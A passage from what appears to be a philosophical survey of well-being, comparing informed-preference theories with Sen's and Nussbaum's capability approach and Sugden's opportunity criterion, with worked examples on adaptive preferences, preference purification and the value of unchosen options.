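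Sen had drawn the same distinction in 1987, between economists who value freedom for its results and those who value it for its own sake. The two groups do not divide along political lines. Milton Friedman defended free choice mainly because it is productive, and the socialists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner defended it because it helps allocate resources well. James Buchanan, a strong supporter of markets, and Karl Marx both valued freedom for its own sake.

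The reply only partly succeeds against Mill. If happiness consists in using one's higher faculties, then using them is part of the good, not just a cause of it. But this applies only to the faculties that people use. An option that someone never takes up can matter to Mill only through its effects, such as the pleasure of deciding or the habit of thinking for oneself. Similarly, on a preference theory, freedom improves a person's life only as far as the person would, on reflection, prefer to have it.

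### Which freedoms

Nussbaum agrees with Sen that freedom is important but thinks he gives too little guidance about which freedoms matter. Some conflict with others, as when a factory's freedom to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy clean air. Others are trivial, like the freedom to ride without a helmet, and a few are bad in themselves. Nussbaum reports that in a public discussion in 2001, Sen answered that freedom is always good though people can use it badly, just as male strength is a good thing that some men use to beat women. This did not satisfy her, because a freedom to rape one's wife without penalty is unjust by definition, not a good thing that some people misuse.

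She therefore names ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She grounds them in human dignity, though informed desire has a supporting role in her justification. The list does more than record what people want, since, as she points out in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), it includes many things that people have often preferred to deny to women.

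Nussbaum holds that a society is not fully just, however rich it is, if any citizen falls below the threshold for any of the ten central capabilities. She treats each person as an end, so a husband's comfort cannot make up for what his wife lacks. Plenty of one capability also cannot make up for too little of another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no country yet meets this standard, though Nussbaum has suggested that Finland may come close.

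Sen wants a way to compare lives, including lives far above or below any threshold, and he allows trade-offs. People need not agree on exact weights. If they value a unit of literacy at anything from a fifth to a half of a unit of health, they can still all agree that one unit of literacy with two of health is better than two of literacy with one of health. Sen accepts that for some purposes the weights should come from the person whose life is being assessed, and for others from the society's shared standards. When they come from the person, his version is close to a theory of informed preferences about functionings.

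Nussbaum's version is further away, partly because it has a different purpose. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), her list is not meant to measure how well a person's life is going as a whole, because she wants political principles that people with different religions and philosophies can share.

### What is good and what makes it good

We can know which things make a life go well without knowing why they are good. Harsanyi and Scanlon disagreed about why they are good, specifically whether things like health are good for people because people want them.

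Sen separates two uses of utility that are easy to confuse. Utility can be the good thing itself, or it can be a way of ranking other good things. His example shows that the two can give opposite answers. To put numbers on it, suppose that a woman always prefers a house to a flat. In the first year she lives in the flat and gets 8 units of enjoyment from it, when the house would have given her 10. By the second year she has moved into the house but has become harder to please, so she gets 6 units from it and would get 4 from the flat. If enjoyment is what is good, she is worse off, because she has gone from 8 to 6. If her preferences serve only to rank homes, she is better off, because she now has the one she prefers.

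A preference theorist can hold that a good life consists of health, friendship, decent work and real choices, and that these are good for people because informed people want them. Harsanyi, for instance, could accept every item on Nussbaum's list and disagree only about why those things are good. The philosopher L. W. Sumner argues that the two kinds of theory converge.

The explanations have different consequences when someone does not want an item on the list. Jayamma, for example, might know all about the moulding job and turn it down. A preference theorist can count having a choice between the two jobs as good in itself, but only for people who would, on reflection, care about having that choice.

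## The case for opportunity without idealized preferences or a list

The argument so far has assumed that Jayamma has a settled preference between moulding and carrying, which careful thought would reveal. Robert Sugden, the economist who complains of "inner rational agents", doubts that people always have such preferences. In experiments, people's choices change with details that seem irrelevant to how well their lives go, and thinking harder may not make those choices consistent. Sugden would therefore judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without trying to find out what people really want or listing what they ought to value.

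### One mug, two prices

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) starts from a 1990 experiment with students and coffee mugs. The experimenters asked one group, for each of a range of sums of money, whether they would rather have the money or a mug. They gave each student in a second group a mug and asked whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but the median student valued the mug at $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. The usual explanation is that the second group was thinking about losing a mug and the first about gaining one, and people give more weight to losses than to gains.

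The groups had different students, but imagine one student, Mia, who would have given the median answer in either group. If she is offered a mug or $5, she takes the $5, but if she is given the mug and then offered $5 for it, she keeps the mug. Her choices don't show which she prefers, and more information wouldn't help, because she can see the mug and knows what $5 will buy. Owning a free mug hardly seems a good reason to value it at twice as much, so one of her two prices looks wrong, though we can't tell from this which one.

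### Keeping the rankings that choices never contradict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, accept that some of these questions have no answer. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the menu and d is an "ancillary condition" that may affect what someone chooses but that an evaluator treats as irrelevant to welfare. Examples are the order of the options, the time of choosing, and which option is labeled "status quo". They count x as better than y for a person, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

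On this test the mug is better for Mia than $2, because she takes the mug in both versions of the experiment, and $10 is better for her than the mug, because she takes the money in both. The test does not rank the mug against $5. If someone breaks her mug, a payment above $7.12 is certainly enough compensation and one below $3.12 is certainly too little. For payments in between, Bernheim and Rangel are content "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

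The relation P* may have gaps, but it never goes round in a circle, so nobody who uses it can fall into the losing cycle of swaps that intransitive preferences allow. To see why, suppose that a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, and put all three options on one menu. The person never chooses b, because a is there, or c, because b is there, or a, because c is there. They would then have to choose nothing from a menu of three, and Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something. ("Nothing" can be on the menu, but then it is one of the options.)

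P* also never overrules a choice. Whatever a person picks from a menu counts as one of the best things on it, because there can be no other option there that they always choose over it. Bernheim and Rangel's example is a shopper who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. When there are thirty, both strawberry and nothing count as possible best choices for her.

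An evaluator who wants more definite answers can leave out choices that people made while confused or distracted. That would help with Richard and his salsa, but it would do little in the case of a woman who is thinking clearly when she turns down a better job because she has always thought of it as men's work.

### The rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, which Hausman calls "preference purification". The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for instance, compare people's decisions with those they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Hausman recommends purification for measuring welfare, although he denies that satisfying purified preferences constitutes well-being.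 Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *On the Econ within* that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

Infante and colleagues grant that purification sometimes works. A household that pays more than it has to for the same electricity because the tariffs are complicated has made a mistake, since it surely prefers to pay less. The tariffs can be ranked by price whatever the household thinks, but there is no comparable way to rank mugs and money.

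Some purifiers use a model of choice instead. In one proposal, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, with only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey as a guide. The doctor fits a model in which the patient gives extra weight to losses and distorts probabilities, then removes both effects. Removing the extra weight on losses would presumably leave Mia with a price near $3.12.

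Infante and colleagues reply that this assumes an error without identifying one. People typically care more about the difference between a 99 per cent and a 100 per cent chance of a large prize than about the difference between 10 and 11 per cent. In the model, they misjudge the chances. But in the experiments they know the chances, because the experimenters have just told them.

They think purifiers picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, and that behavioural economists have no evidence that such an agent exists. Their main argument is a thought experiment. Joe, in a cafeteria, picks the cream cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when that is at the front. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory that holds every published fact. He knows what each dish would do for his health and how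 much he would enjoy it. Suppose this doesn't settle which is better for him overall, and he feels the same pull as Joe towards whichever dish is in front. He breaks no rule of sound reasoning by following that pull, so perfect reasoning would leave Joe's choices as inconsistent as before.

A purifier could insist that a rational person must have a complete ranking. SuperReasoner would then have to make one up, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would be strange to call the result Joe's true preference. Infante and colleagues don't object to a doctor tidying up a patient's answers to use a model, as long as the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient wanted all along.

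Fumagalli replies that a theory that only sets conditions on preferences can do without the inner agent. He offers Bernheim and Rangel's method as proof, since it finds rankings in people's choices without assuming that people already have a complete set of them. Bernheim thinks that people often combine the different aspects of their experience only when they have to choose. In his later work, he counts a choice as a mistake only if the person had the information to read the options correctly but misread them, and would otherwise have chosen differently.

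*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification in a similar way, by separating structural rationality, which concerns whether someone's attitudes fit together, from procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. Similarly, a teacher can correct a pupil's grammar without supposing that there is a grammarian inside the pupil.

This seems right, and it answers the charge that the theory has to invent a hidden agent. But the rules of grammar don't always determine which correction to make. "The dogs barks" could become "the dog barks" or "the dogs bark", and Mia could become consistent by lowering one price or raising the other. Fumagalli can accept this because he never promised a complete ranking, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who says that ideal preferences always determine what is good for a person.

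Jayamma's preferences could have gaps of this kind too. She might take the moulding job if the kiln presented it as a promotion she had earned, but refuse it if presented as giving up her old work. If she understood the job equally well both times, her informed preferences would not settle whether moulding was better for her. Her answer may well be steadier than Mia's because the difference in pay and safety is large, but that is a guess and does not follow from the theory.

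### More opportunity, whatever people want

Sugden's *opportunity criterion* holds that more opportunity is better for a person whether or not their preferences are coherent. One menu is better than another if it contains everything on the other menu and something more. A choice between the mug and $5 is therefore better for Mia than getting the mug alone or $5 alone, and we can say this without knowing which she "really" prefers.

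The criterion looks more natural when it is addressed to citizens rather than to a planner. A benevolent planner deciding what Joe should eat needs to know what is good for him, while Joe only needs to be able to get cake when he wants cake and fruit when he wants fruit. As Infante and colleagues point out, people who know that their choices depend on context might still want public officials to respect those choices. The criterion doesn't settle where the cafeteria should put the cake, since Joe has the same menu either way.

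Sugden (2010), in *Opportunity as mutual advantage*, bases the case for opportunity on the idea that people are responsible rather than rational agents. A responsible person treats past, present and future actions as their own, even when their wants have changed. Someone who buys a guitar in January and sells it at a loss in June has done what they wanted both times, and on Sugden's view it was good for them to be able to do both. He also thinks opportunity is open-ended, so nobody can measure it by listing everything a person could choose. This gives him a reason to favour markets, where people can make any exchange that someone else will agree to, including exchanges that no official thought of.

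Not everyone will see themselves this way. Someone caught in the losing cycle of swaps may accept every swap as their own choice and still wish that something had stopped them.

Under Sugden's criterion, though, opening the moulding jobs to women would be better for Jayamma whether or not she applied, because it would add an option and take none away from her. Sugden doesn't have to discover her deeper preferences, as Baber does, or show that moulding is the more valuable work. The male moulders might face more competition for their jobs, and the criterion provides no way to weigh their loss against her gain.

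### Who decides what people have reason to want

Sugden and Sen both value options, and both think that people's desires can adapt to hardship. *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire* (Sugden 2006) addresses their dispute over what to do when those two ideas conflict. Sen ties a person's well-being to the freedom to choose what the person has *reason* to desire, and he looks to democratic politics to judge what that is. Sugden sides with Mill, who, as Sugden reads him, ties well-being to the freedom to act on one's own desires, whatever they are, given a fair initial distribution of resources.

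He worries that other people would end up judging a person's desires. Suppose most people in a town think nobody has reason to gamble. If they close the betting shop, a few of their neighbours can no longer do something they want to do, but by the town's standard those neighbours lose no freedom worth having. The majority may also have adapted their views to their circumstances. In a town where nearly everyone, women included, thinks moulding bricks is men's work, a vote on what women have reason to want could repeat the prejudice that Sen hoped reasoning would correct.

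Sen replies that the reasoning belongs first to the person whose life it is. He counts the ability to examine and revise one's own preferences as part of freedom, whether or not one ever uses it. He has also long held that some choices belong to individuals alone. His condition of minimal liberty requires that at least two people each be decisive over at least one pair of alternatives, so that if such a person prefers x to y, society must rank x above y too, even if a majority prefers y.

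Qizilbash (2011), in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, judges that Sugden's attack succeeds only on a narrow reading of Sen and has less force on a broad one. If the capability approach judged lives only by access to options that society thinks valuable, it would leave too little room for liberty, and Sen himself criticizes the approach, read narrowly, for that reason. Sugden also cites Nussbaum to support his case, but Qizilbash thinks the central part of the attack is weaker against her, because she follows Mill in letting people act on any desires as long as they don't harm others.

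Qizilbash seems right about what Sen and Nussbaum believe, but Sugden also worries about what officials might do with their ideas. A ministry with a list of valuable functionings and a limited budget can easily start treating everything else people want as unimportant. According to Qizilbash, both Sen and Nussbaum recognize this danger.

### Wants that people have to learn

Sugden's criterion also has trouble with adaptation. Suppose the women outside Mahabubnagar had received money instead of a consciousness-raising programme. The criterion would count this as an improvement because their opportunities would have grown. But they didn't consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unsanitary, so they might have spent none of the money on clean water. They would have had the opportunity to be healthy without knowing they had any use for it.

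The economist Christian Schubert raises the more general worry that people learn their preferences, so what they come to want depends on what they have tried and had the chance to find out. A teenager who signs up for a year of violin lessons gives up some free evenings in the hope of becoming someone who loves playing. She may even want a contract that stops her from quitting in the second month, when she still plays badly. Under the opportunity criterion, the contract is a loss of options, although she might reasonably see it as a way of getting a better life.

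People also care how their choices come about. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Sugden values a person's sense of being in control of what they do. The paper uses self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, to argue that options alone don't produce that sense. People also need "agentic capabilities", such as the ability to weigh their options and form preferences they can stand behind.

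The opportunity criterion ranks the table with thirty jams above the table with two because it offers everything on the smaller table and much more, yet Bernheim and Rangel's shopper walks away from it with nothing. Sen wrote in 1992 that more freedom of choice can sometimes "bemuse and befuddle" people. A larger menu can also make it easier for a seller to hide a bad deal or steer customers towards a particular product, and a customer who finds out later may not feel that the choice was really theirs.

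Sugden could answer that a person who dislikes the big table can shop at the small one, as long as both exist. This answer is good when people know which shop suits them, but weaker when they don't notice that the display is steering them. A government can help them notice without deciding what anyone should buy, for example by requiring lenders to state their charges in the same format or by teaching people to compare loans. The women outside Mahabubnagar needed this kind of help in addition to a well.

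### Options without a ranking

Sugden and the capability theorists agree that a person can lose something when an option disappears, even one they would never have taken. They disagree about whether some options are worth more than others. Suppose the kiln could offer Jayamma only one new job, either moulding bricks or sweeping the yard for the same pay as carrying them. Sen can say that the chance to mould adds more to her freedom, because moulding is the better job. Under the opportunity criterion, adding either job is better than carrying alone, but the two resulting menus can't be ranked, because neither contains the other. Economists have proposed formulas for comparing such menus, but the criterion doesn't include one.

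Deciding who should get what constantly requires such comparisons. Sugden suggests treating fairness between people as a question of real income, roughly what their money will buy. This avoids judging what they buy, and it would capture most of the difference between moulding and sweeping if moulding paid twice as much. But it brings back the problem Sen began with. Two people with the same real income can both afford a bicycle, even if one of them has no legs and can't ride it.

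## Does filtering preferences presuppose an objective good?

Sugden avoids having to correct anyone's preferences. A defender of idealized preferences has to correct some of them, and so needs a way to tell which ones. Critics suspect that the theorist's own view of a good life comes in at this point. They can put the charge as an argument:

1. A theorist who filters preferences needs a criterion for deciding which ones to remove.
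2. A purely procedural criterion looks at how someone formed a preference, or how it fits with their other attitudes, but not at what it is a preference for. Such a criterion lets some bad preferences through.
3. A criterion that stops those preferences relies on a view of what is good.
4. So once the filter is strict enough, that view settles how well people are doing, and their preferences no longer do.

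Nussbaum thinks any procedure for filtering preferences that we could accept would have so many values built in that it "collapses, in effect, into a substantive good approach", meaning one that starts from an account of what is worth having.

### Laundering from the inside

In *Laundering preferences*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, the political theorist Goodin (1995) tries to show that preference theorists can exclude ugly preferences without relying on anything outside their own theory. If they look only at amounts of utility, they can't distinguish between a starving man's gain from a meal and his gain from indulging his sadism. The usual remedy is to give his potential victims rights. Goodin calls this an output filter, because rights rule out certain decisions however many people want them. He prefers an input filter, which leaves certain preferences out of the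 count from the start.

Suppose many people in a town want to bar a minority from public swimming pools. A right of equal access prevents the ban, but the same hostility can still affect the vote on whether to build a pool. An input filter would exclude the hostility from both decisions. Goodin adds that officials disrespect the minority by counting such preferences, even if a right then protects its members.

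Goodin offers five grounds for laundering preferences, and three of them concern what a person wants overall. People may choose in ignorance, as Ron did when he asked for the wrong drug. They may have a preference they wish they didn't have. Or their other commitments may imply a preference that they don't acknowledge. He uses the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's example of a driver who knows the risks but won't fasten his seat belt. The driver has plans that depend on his staying alive, so Dworkin expects to find an inconsistency in the driver's calculations.

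Goodin also uses implied preferences to argue against sadism. A sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog because other people recognize the man's dignity. If the government adopted his view and treated his victims as animals, the sadist would enjoy hurting them no more than kicking dogs. Goodin concludes that the sadist's own preferences imply that public policy should respect human dignity.

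This argument is ingenious, but it proves less than Goodin needs. It gives the sadist a reason to want the law to recognize his victims' dignity, but also a reason to want some private opportunities to violate it.

Another ground for filtering preferences is mutual forbearance, where people might agree to give up their wishes to meddle in one another's lives, much as they agree not to steal from one another. But a secure majority may never need anything from a small minority in return. Goodin accepts that only moral principles can explain why such a majority tolerates rules protecting that minority.

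Goodin also thinks that people launder their own preferences when they decide things together. Observers of village meetings in Thailand found that people often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because the community's interests became more important to them during the discussion. Someone who just wants a road past his own house may be embarrassed to say so in public, but Goodin admits that public discussion would not filter out the "principled malevolence" of someone who believes on principle that a certain group deserves to suffer, and who may feel no embarrassment about saying so. He also admits that theorists may eventually want to launder more than people's own preferences can justify, and would then have to use "ideal-regarding principles", which judge wants by an outside standard. So he grants much of premise 3, though he thinks critics turn to outside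 standards too early.

### Sympathy with sadists

Goodin takes his remaining ground for filtering preferences from Harsanyi, who excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility. In a passage Goodin quotes, Harsanyi argues that we care about satisfying other people's preferences only because of human sympathy, and that sympathy can hardly require us to help sadists cause needless suffering, even if a great many of them would enjoy it very much.

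Nussbaum does not want to count the sadists' preferences either, but she holds Harsanyi to his own aim of basing social choice on welfare. If welfare is the satisfaction of informed preferences, a well-informed sadist who gets his way is better off. Harsanyi therefore excludes something that his own theory counts as welfare, and he does so because of a moral view about how people should treat each other. Nussbaum thinks that he, Brandt and the economist Gary Becker all show how hard it is to say something sensible within a welfarist framework.

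She seems right. If we relied on sympathy alone, we would weigh the sadists' pleasure against the victims' pain, and with enough sadists the pleasure might be greater. Harsanyi says the number of sadists makes no difference, so he must be relying on a principle about which wishes deserve sympathy.

Harsanyi is more open about having two standards in his later paper. He writes that we can judge people's choices by their own informed preferences and by other people's "morally protected interests", and that no other standard is relevant. He takes the second standard from rule utilitarianism, the view that the right moral rules are those that would produce the most social utility if people followed them. But those rules can't justify excluding malice, because we must know whether malice counts towards social utility before we can work out which rules produce the most of it.

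### Two preferences and four filters

In premise 2, "bad" can mean bad for other people or bad for the person who has the preference.

A foreman at a kiln like Jayamma's wants to keep women out of the moulding jobs because he enjoys seeing them humiliated. Meena, who lives nearby, eats last and least because she thinks her health matters less than her husband's or her sons'. She is not unhappy about it. Nussbaum quotes a story by the Bengali writer Rabindranath Tagore in which a wife explains that neglect does not seem unjust to people with low self-regard, "and so it does not cause them pain".

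| Filter | The foreman's malice | Meena's deference |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Passes | Passes, unless it rests on a mistake about nutrition |
| Consistency | Passes | May conflict with her other wants |
| History of formation | Passes, if he had a comfortable upbringing | Stopped, if she learned it under threat |
| Content | Stopped | Stopped, along with some admirable preferences |

Learning the facts would change little about what the foreman or Meena wants. The foreman may think that women are too weak to mould bricks, but he would enjoy humiliating them even if he learned that they aren't. Meena may think that women need hardly any food, and a health visitor could correct that with evidence, but evidence of that kind could not show her that her health matters as much as her husband's. A theorist could count the equal worth of all people among the facts an informed person knows, but the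 filter would then contain a view about value labelled as information.

The foreman is also consistent. He would hate to be humiliated, but he can want others to be humiliated without contradicting himself. Meena's preferences may be less consistent. Perhaps she wants her daughters to eat properly and can't say why they should have enough when she shouldn't. This conflict gives her a reason to change something, but she could resolve it either by eating more or by giving her daughters less.

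Suppose Meena's elders slapped her whenever she asked for more food. A theorist who discards preferences acquired under threat would discard hers but keep those of the foreman, who grew up in comfort and simply found that he liked humiliating people. The theorist also needs a way to tell good upbringing from bad. A girl whose parents slapped her for hitting her brother may grow up with a lasting dislike of violence, which few theorists would discard. Harsanyi doesn't filter preferences by their history in this way. He thinks people's informed preferences differ partly because of social influences, and he doesn't treat this as a defect.

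Anyone who filters preferences by their history has to ask what else a person could have done or become, which is largely a question about her capabilities. If Meena never had the option of a full plate, we have reason to doubt that her preference for a small one shows what is good for her. A preference theorist can use capabilities as evidence in this way without holding that they are good in themselves.

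Only the filter by content excludes both preferences. A rule against counting wishes for other people's humiliation excludes the foreman's. A rule against counting a person's wish to put herself last excludes Meena's, but it also excludes a nun's wish to keep her vow of obedience and a father's wish to go without so that his children can study. The theorist might exempt the nun because she chose her order freely, which brings back the filter by history, or because her way of life is worthwhile, which is a view about the good.

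### Is information neutral?

Preference theorists often reply that accuracy and consistency are norms of reasoning, not of the good. In an example from Infante and colleagues, a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate promotes the child's welfare but doesn't correct a mistake, because eating chocolate really is as pleasant as the child thinks. A friend who tells Richard about the salmonella, by contrast, only corrects a false belief about his dinner.

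In a stronger version of premise 1, every criterion for correcting preferences is already a view of the good. The reply is that some criteria are not. This is mostly right, but "complete information" is less neutral than it sounds. Nobody wants a person to have every fact, so someone has to decide which facts matter and how the person should take them in.

Harsanyi asks only for relevant information, and uses an example from Griffin to show why. A man dislikes caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. Harsanyi says the man's informed preference is to have caviar if his palate is trained and not to have it otherwise. A theorist who considered only what the man would like after training would give him caviar while he still dislikes it.

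What counts as relevant also depends on why we care about preferences. McQuillin and Sugden (2012), in *Reconciling normative and behavioural economics*, distinguish three traditional reasons for satisfying them: the value of happiness, people's own assessments of their well-being, and freedom. When preferences are incoherent, these reasons lead to different policies, and they seem to require different information too. If happiness matters, a woman deciding whether to stay married needs to know how she will feel. If her own assessment of her life matters, she may also need to know whether her husband is faithful, even if she would be happier not knowing. If freedom matters, she mainly needs to know whether she can leave. So "complete information" is a normative notion, because deciding when information is complete requires deciding what it is for.

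Brandt recommends giving people information vividly and at suitable moments, so someone must also choose which moments are suitable. In a 1998 field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than if they chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. At both times they knew what an apple and a Mars bar were, but hunger made it easier to imagine how filling the Mars bar would be. The facts about the snacks don't determine which moment is suitable for considering them.

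Still, a theorist can settle such questions without deciding that apples are better than Mars bars. The larger difficulty is that this reply doesn't challenge premises 2 and 3. To stop the argument, the reply's defenders must also deny that the preferences that pass the filter are bad for those who hold them. This is easy enough in Harsanyi's example of Peter, a gifted young man who chooses history over mathematics. If Peter is right about his abilities and prospects, Harsanyi sees no basis for telling him that mathematics is the more valuable career. It is harder to deny that Meena's preferences are bad for her.

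Harsanyi himself doesn't always accept the preferences that pass his filter. In a note, he classes Rawls's grass counter as psychologically disturbed, because the more pointless someone's behaviour looks, the more plausible he finds that explanation. This is fair if pointlessness is only evidence of a disturbance, because we can then ask whether the man feels driven to count and wishes he could stop. If he says he loves counting and can stop when he wants, a theorist who still sets his preference aside is judging its content.

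### What society should satisfy

A different reply denies premise 3 for malicious preferences. The rule that stops the foreman relies on a view of what people owe each other, not of what is good for him. Harsanyi would exclude people's preferences about others from social utility even if those preferences still count toward each person's own utility. On this view, the foreman may well be better off when women fail, but his gain does not count toward social utility. It is not strange to separate what benefits a person from what counts morally. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks what we should promote on people's behalf when we take them into account morally, and the answer need not include everything they want.

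The economist Yew-Kwang Ng would ignore all pure concern for other people's welfare in social evaluation, whether it is kind or malicious. He argues that including it counts the same welfare more than once. If a popular child's happiness counted again for each person who wished her well, it would outweigh an orphan's. This rule has the advantage that nobody has to decide which wishes are nasty. But Ng does count the happiness people get from seeing others happy, so it seems he must also count the foreman's enjoyment. His rule is better at excluding the wishes of someone who wants others harmed but gets no pleasure from it.

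The denial holds for malice, though anyone who makes it has to give up the idea that welfare alone can settle what a society should do. Nussbaum's criticism succeeds against that idea, but it doesn't show that the foreman's own good consists in anything other than his informed preferences.

None of this helps with Meena, whose small meals wrong nobody else. Voorhoeve describes a theory, which he attributes to the philosopher Richard Arneson, on which a person's welfare consists in satisfying her ideally rational, self-regarding preferences. The self-regarding restriction excludes the foreman's wish to see women humiliated, but not Meena's preference, which is about her own dinner. A government could still make sure she has enough food available, on the grounds that everyone has a right to it, and let her decide whether to eat it. But a theorist who says that she is worse off because she prefers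 less needs some claim about what is good for her.

### Whose standards?

Meena herself might make that claim. If a person's own standards can serve as the filter, premise 3 is false, because a strict filter need not rely on the theorist's view of what is good. Harsanyi makes this argument against Brandt. Suppose an addict's craving survives cognitive psychotherapy, but he still thinks he would be better off without it. Brandt's test would count the craving as rational. Harsanyi asks why the addict should let an "arbitrary psychological procedure" overrule his own judgment, and suggests that he try medication or hypnosis instead. Here the addict's own judgment filters out the craving, so the theorist doesn't have to decide whether drugs are bad for him.

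The denial holds for people like the addict. It would also hold for Meena if she believed that everyone in a family should have enough to eat but had never thought to include herself. But the same conditions can shape both people's standards and their preferences. According to Nussbaum, Vasanti now has firm views about her bodily integrity and helps other battered women report their husbands to the police. For much of her marriage, though, she seems to have regarded beatings as painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Her standards then would have given her little reason to reject her wish to stay and put up with the beatings.

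Meena, too, might think it over and still approve of eating last. If Nussbaum will accept only a procedure that rejects Meena's preference even then, every procedure she accepts will have a view of the good built into it, because she has made that a condition of accepting one. A preference theorist can reject this condition, but must then say that a well-informed Meena who still prefers her small plate is better off with it than with a full one.

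## Can a preference standard value options nobody chooses?

A preference theorist can say that Meena is better off with her small plate without wanting anyone to keep the full one from her. Suppose her household starts serving her a full plate every evening, and she still eats the same small portion. A capability theorist would say that she has gained something, because she could now eat properly. A preference theorist would find it harder to say what she has gained, since she eats exactly what she did before.

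Sen's example of four ways of life, where B, C and D disappear and only A is left, raises the same difficulty. Preference theorists who want to agree with him that this is a loss can appeal to the chance that the person will want B later, to how easily the person might have wanted it, or to a wish to have the choice.

### A menu worth no more than its best option

Economists call their usual rule for valuing a budget set *indirect utility*. It makes any menu worth exactly as much as its best option. If u(x) is the value of option x to the person, the value of a menu M is

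V(M) = max over x in M of u(x).

Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010) illustrates the rule with Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. Under indirect utility, Jill is no better off choosing engineering from many attractive careers than she would be if engineering were the only job open to her.

Sen's contrast between fasting and starving is only a limited problem for this rule. Most starving people would eat if they could, so food would improve their menu. The rule misses only a loss to the person who is fasting. Suppose a man rates fasting today at 10 and eating at 3. With food in the house, his menu is worth 10. If someone takes the food away, his menu is still worth 10, even though he can no longer choose to eat.

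Baber's defence of poor women's preferences relies on much the same rule. She wants them to have more options so that they can get things they rank higher, and she denies that autonomy or self-determination has any value beyond helping people satisfy their preferences. On this view, offering Jayamma a moulding job makes her better off because she would take it, but offering her work sweeping the yard, which she would turn down, does not.

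This position is consistent and has some appeal, since nobody can live more than one of the lives open to them. As Foster points out, anyone who departs from indirect utility has to explain how unchosen options do a person any good. Otherwise the departure looks ad hoc.

### Not knowing what one will want

One explanation is that people often have to choose a menu before they know what they will want from it. Someone booking a restaurant for next month may prefer a place that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only one of them. Indirect utility can't account for this, because it makes a menu worth only as much as its best dish. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed that such choices can be explained by treating the person as uncertain about their future tastes.

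The economist Kenneth Arrow later used the same idea to measure freedom. Let s stand for one of the ways a person's tastes might turn out, p(s) for its probability, and u(x, s) for the value of option x if they turn out that way. The value of a menu is then

V(M) = sum over s of p(s) · max over x in M of u(x, s).

For each possible set of tastes, we find the value of the best option on the menu, then average these values, weighting each by how likely those tastes are.

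Suppose Jill is undecided between engineering and teaching. There is a 0.7 chance that she will turn out to prefer engineering, in which case engineering would be worth 10 to her and teaching 4. There is a 0.3 chance that she will prefer teaching, in which case teaching would be worth 8 and engineering 2.

| Menu | Best value if she prefers engineering (0.7) | Best value if she prefers teaching (0.3) | Expected value |
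|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering only | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Teaching only | 4 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Both | 10 | 8 | 9.4 |

Adding teaching to a menu that has only engineering raises the menu's value to Jill from 7.6 to 9.4, because she has a 0.3 chance of gaining 6 from the option. She will probably never teach, but the option is worth 1.8 to her now. If she were certain to prefer engineering, both menus would be worth 10 and the option of teaching would add nothing.

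The calculation assumes that Jill finds out what she likes before she has to choose a career. If she must choose first, she can do no better than pick engineering and expect 7.6, so having teaching as an option doesn't help. Foster makes a similar point with Kamala, a Bollywood fan who wants dancing on some nights and fights on others. If she picks a film once she knows her mood, she needs only one film full of dancing and one full of fights, and a film with a little of each would add nothing. If she has to book in advance, she may want the mixed film, because she won't hate it whatever her mood.

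This way of valuing options fits easily into a preference theory, since options help people by satisfying preferences they may come to have. It explains why closing a profession to twenty-year-olds usually costs them more than closing it to sixty-year-olds. (Sen also values the freedom to change one's mind for its own sake, used or not.)

But adaptation can reduce the value of an option by making it less likely that a person will ever want it. Imagine that Jayamma at twenty has a 0.3 chance of coming to want the moulding job, and that getting it would then be worth 6 to her. Her expected loss from being shut out is 1.8. After decades at the kiln, the chance has fallen to 0.01 and the expected loss to 0.06. The more her exclusion has changed what she might want, the less it seems to harm her. Sen and Nussbaum made the same complaint about theories that count satisfied wants.

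A defender of informed preferences could correct Jayamma's estimate. An adviser who had seen women take up such work at other kilns might know that her chance of wanting it was much higher than she thought. This would help in some cases, but an adviser who knew exactly how her tastes would develop would know which option she was going to want, and so could not give the others any weight. Unless her future tastes are undetermined, then, ideal preferences bring us back to indirect utility. Only informed preferences, which stop short of perfect knowledge, leave any value for an option she will never want.

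Kreps's result also shows only that people with a taste for flexibility choose *as if* they were uncertain, not that they are. Suppose a restaurant critic will want exactly one of ten dishes tomorrow, each equally likely, and will get nothing from the other nine. A menu with four of the dishes gives her a 4 in 10 chance of being satisfied, and one with seven gives her a 7 in 10 chance, so she ranks menus by their length. Someone who enjoys having lots of options would rank them the same way. We could not tell from their choices between menus which of them was uncertain and which just liked having a choice.

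### Preferences one could easily have had

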